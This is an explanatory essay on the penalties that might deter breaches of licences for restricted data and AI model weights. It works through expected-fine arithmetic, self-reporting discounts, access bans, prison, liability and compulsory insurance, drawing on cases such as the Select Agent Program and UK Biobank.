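A company that breaks its licence deliberately may be comparing what it stands to gain with what it expects to lose. Let G be the gain, F the fine and p the chance that the company ends up paying. In the simplest model, the fine deters if:

p × F ≥ G

Suppose a company could earn $20 million by secretly selling weights it had promised to keep in the facility. A fine of twice that gain, or $40 million, would deter the sale only if the chance of being caught and fined were at least 50%. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, and the chance would need to be only about 3.3%.

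| Penalty for a breach worth $20 million | Amount | Lowest chance of paying that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program's maximum for one violation by an organisation | $0.5 million | None |
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | None |
| Twice the gain | $40 million | 50% |
| Twice the gain, plus confiscation of the gain | $60 million | 33.3% |
| 3% of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | 3.3% |

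The first two penalties would fail even if the authorities caught every offender, unless they could count one scheme as dozens of violations. Confiscation helps because offenders who get caught lose the $20 million.

An offender is less likely to pay a penalty than to be detected, because the authorities can't prove every breach they detect. If they can prove only 60% of detected breaches, they would have to detect about 83% of all breaches for an offender to face a 50% chance of paying. Nobody knows the real detection rate for stolen data or weights. UK Biobank learned from an anonymous email that its data was listed for sale, which suggests that the rate could be low.

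A fine set as a percentage of turnover works well against a large company but not a small one. For a start-up with a turnover of $20 million, a 3% fine is $600,000. European law addresses this with an alternative maximum of €15 million.

### Where the sum fails

The calculation assumes that offenders know their chance of being fined, care only about money, are deterred as much by a small chance of a huge fine as by the certainty of a smaller one, and can pay the fine. Each of these assumptions is false in some of the most important cases.

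A court can fine a foreign company, but if the company has no property in the country and its own government won't cooperate, the chance of collecting the fine is close to zero and a larger fine makes no difference. The United States can still block the company from American markets, as it did with the Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding.

Some offenders can't pay large fines. A start-up with only $2 million can pay at most $2 million, whatever fine the law allows. Regulators can try to stop a company from using bankruptcy to escape a penalty. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* describes orders written so that the FTC could argue in a bankruptcy case that the debt came from fraud and should survive. Even if the debt survives, the company may still lack the money to pay it.

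People who leak data through carelessness don't weigh a gain against a fine. The UK Biobank researchers who posted health records with their code by mistake, for example, had nothing to gain. A fine can still change how much their employer spends on prevention. Suppose better security would cost $500,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a punishable leak from 5% to 1%. The security would save the employer money only if the fine were more than $12.5 million, because 4% of $12.5 million is $500,000. For a university, being required to use a checking tool would cost less than facing a fine that large.

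The worst harms could cost more than any fine would cover. If stolen weights helped someone cause a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, fining a company its entire yearly turnover of $20 billion would cover 2% of the damage. A person who wants to cause a pandemic also isn't looking for a profit. For the most dangerous data, a government therefore has to rely mainly on restricting access, and penalties serve mostly to make licence holders careful.

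### Leniency for people who report themselves

A company often learns of its own breach long before the regulator does. Suppose the fine is $40 million and the company puts its chance of being caught at 20%. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $8 million. If the regulator halves the fine for companies that confess, confessing costs $20 million, so the company does better on average by staying silent. For confessing to cost no more than silence, the reduced fine must be $8 million or less, a discount of at least 80%. In general, the discount must be at least 1 − p, where p is the company's estimate of its chance of being caught.

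A discount of exactly 80% wouldn't weaken deterrence in this model, since the company expects to lose $8 million whether or not it confesses. The regulator would also hear about the breach while there was still time to look for copies. But a company could plan to sell the weights, keep the $20 million profit, then confess and pay a fine of only $8 million. The discount should therefore apply only to the fine, with the profit always taken away, and should be smaller for a company that broke the rules deliberately.

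Incentives for individuals matter as much as those for companies. Suppose three employees know about an illegal sale and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If immunity for the first to come forward raised each employee's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 66%. A fine of twice the gain would then be enough to deter the sale, provided every report led to a penalty. The chance of a report would be lower if the employees were friends who protected each other.

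NIH's practice of waiving penalties for researchers who report their own mistakes fits this reasoning. The Select Agent Program also depends heavily on reports. In 2024 laboratories sent it 273 reports of releases, mostly possible exposures of staff, and none of the releases led to illness. A programme that punished every reported release would probably receive far fewer reports.

### Losing access

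Banning an offender from future access costs the regulator little and works against foreign offenders, because the data provider only has to stop serving them. The strength of the deterrent depends on how much the offender will need the data in future. If access is worth $5 million a year to a company for the next five years, losing it costs the company about $25 million. A ban alone would then deter a breach that would gain the company $20 million, if the chance of being caught is at least 80%. A company that has already copied all the data it wants would lose much less from a ban.

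Bans can also punish people who did nothing wrong. If one researcher lends out an account, a ban on the whole hospital stops every colleague's work. The threat of such a ban gives colleagues a reason to watch each other, but it may also lead them to hide a problem. The Select Agent Program can suspend just the part of an organisation where the problem lies, and the data board should be able to do the same.

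### Prison

A manager who approves an illegal sale may earn a bonus from it, while the shareholders pay the fine. Prison is a threat to the manager personally, and also to people with no money to lose. It should be reserved for deliberate acts, such as selling restricted weights, lying on an application or concealing a known breach. If an honest mistake could lead to prison, scientists would have good reason to avoid the field or to say nothing when something went wrong.

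The maximum sentence matters less than the sentence a court is likely to impose, which in Ding's case was less than a year. Prosecutors have to show what the defendant knew, which is easier if every user has signed plain terms and the facility's logs record who did what. A prison sentence, like a fine, has little effect on someone who has left the country for good.

Lesser breaches can remain civil matters. HHS-OIG's *Florida Company Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2018) describes a close parallel to passing on restricted weights, in which a company paid $100,000 to settle a claim that it had sent a toxin to an unregistered recipient without permission. Passing on model weights would deserve a larger penalty, because the recipient could make any number of further copies.

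### Liability and insurance

Fines go to the government, while liability rules make the licence holder compensate the people who were hurt. Under a negligence rule, victims have to prove that the licence holder took too little care. Under strict liability, the licence holder pays even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to consider precautions that no regulator has thought of.

Victims must usually connect their injury to the breach, which would often be impossible. If an attacker used a biological model, investigators might find the pathogen but not the model, and similar models might be available from several sources. Watermarks could help if they remained detectable. A law could instead presume that a leaked model contributed to the harm unless its owner proved otherwise, but a company might then have to pay for harm caused by somebody else's leak.

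Compulsory insurance would help with companies that have no assets. A licence might require $100 million of cover, which would give the insurer a reason to inspect the company and charge more for poor security. But the cover would be hard to price without a history of claims. If the chance of a full claim is one in 1,000 each year, the insurer's average annual cost is $100,000; if the chance is one in 100, the cost is $1 million. An insurer that can't tell which is closer might charge far too much or refuse to offer cover.

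American law on nuclear accidents requires reactor operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, and it limits their total liability. A similar pool for restricted models would have far fewer resources if most members were university laboratories, so the government would have to cover the largest losses. Each company should still pay the first part of any claim itself, because a company with complete cover would have less reason to keep its weights secure.
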